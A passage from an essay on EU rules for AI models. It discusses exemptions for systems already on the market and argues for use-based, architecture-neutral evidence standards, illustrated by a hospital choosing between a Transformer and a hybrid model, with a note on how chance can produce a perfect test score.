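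Current EU rules partly support this objection. Under the code of practice, a model that was on the market before the chapter's publication in July 2025 can serve as a safe reference without having passed the code's full assessment, as long as the developer knows enough about it and has no other reason to consider its risks unacceptable. The AI Act has a similar exemption for high-risk systems. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas's blog post *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the rules take effect can keep selling the same type and model without additional obligations while the design stays unchanged. The full requirements apply if the design changes significantly. These exemptions also protect hybrids already on the market, but most established models are Transformers.

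The best reply is that the evidence required should depend on the use and be the same for every design. The hospital's Transformer should face the same 1-in-1,000 limit as the hybrid. In the example, neither would meet it on its own, so the hospital would need an additional safeguard whichever it chose, and would then have good reason to prefer the hybrid. This approach fits CERRE's recommendation that any technical thresholds stay neutral between technologies. The reply defends the principle, but it also implies that the exemptions for older systems are hard to justify where failure can injure someone.

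An established system may still have one fair advantage in its history of use, but that history counts as evidence only if someone looked for failures. If a hospital has run a Transformer on 100,000 records but never checked which interactions it missed, the hospital has learned very little about the model's miss rate.

Testing a new design also takes less work once a good set of cases exists, because a hospital can use the same 3,000 cases to compare several designs. The hospital should then test the model it chooses again on new cases, because a model can pass the first test by chance. If ten models each miss 1 in 1,000 interactions and their errors are independent, there is about a 40 percent chance that at least one will get a perfect score on the 3,000 cases.
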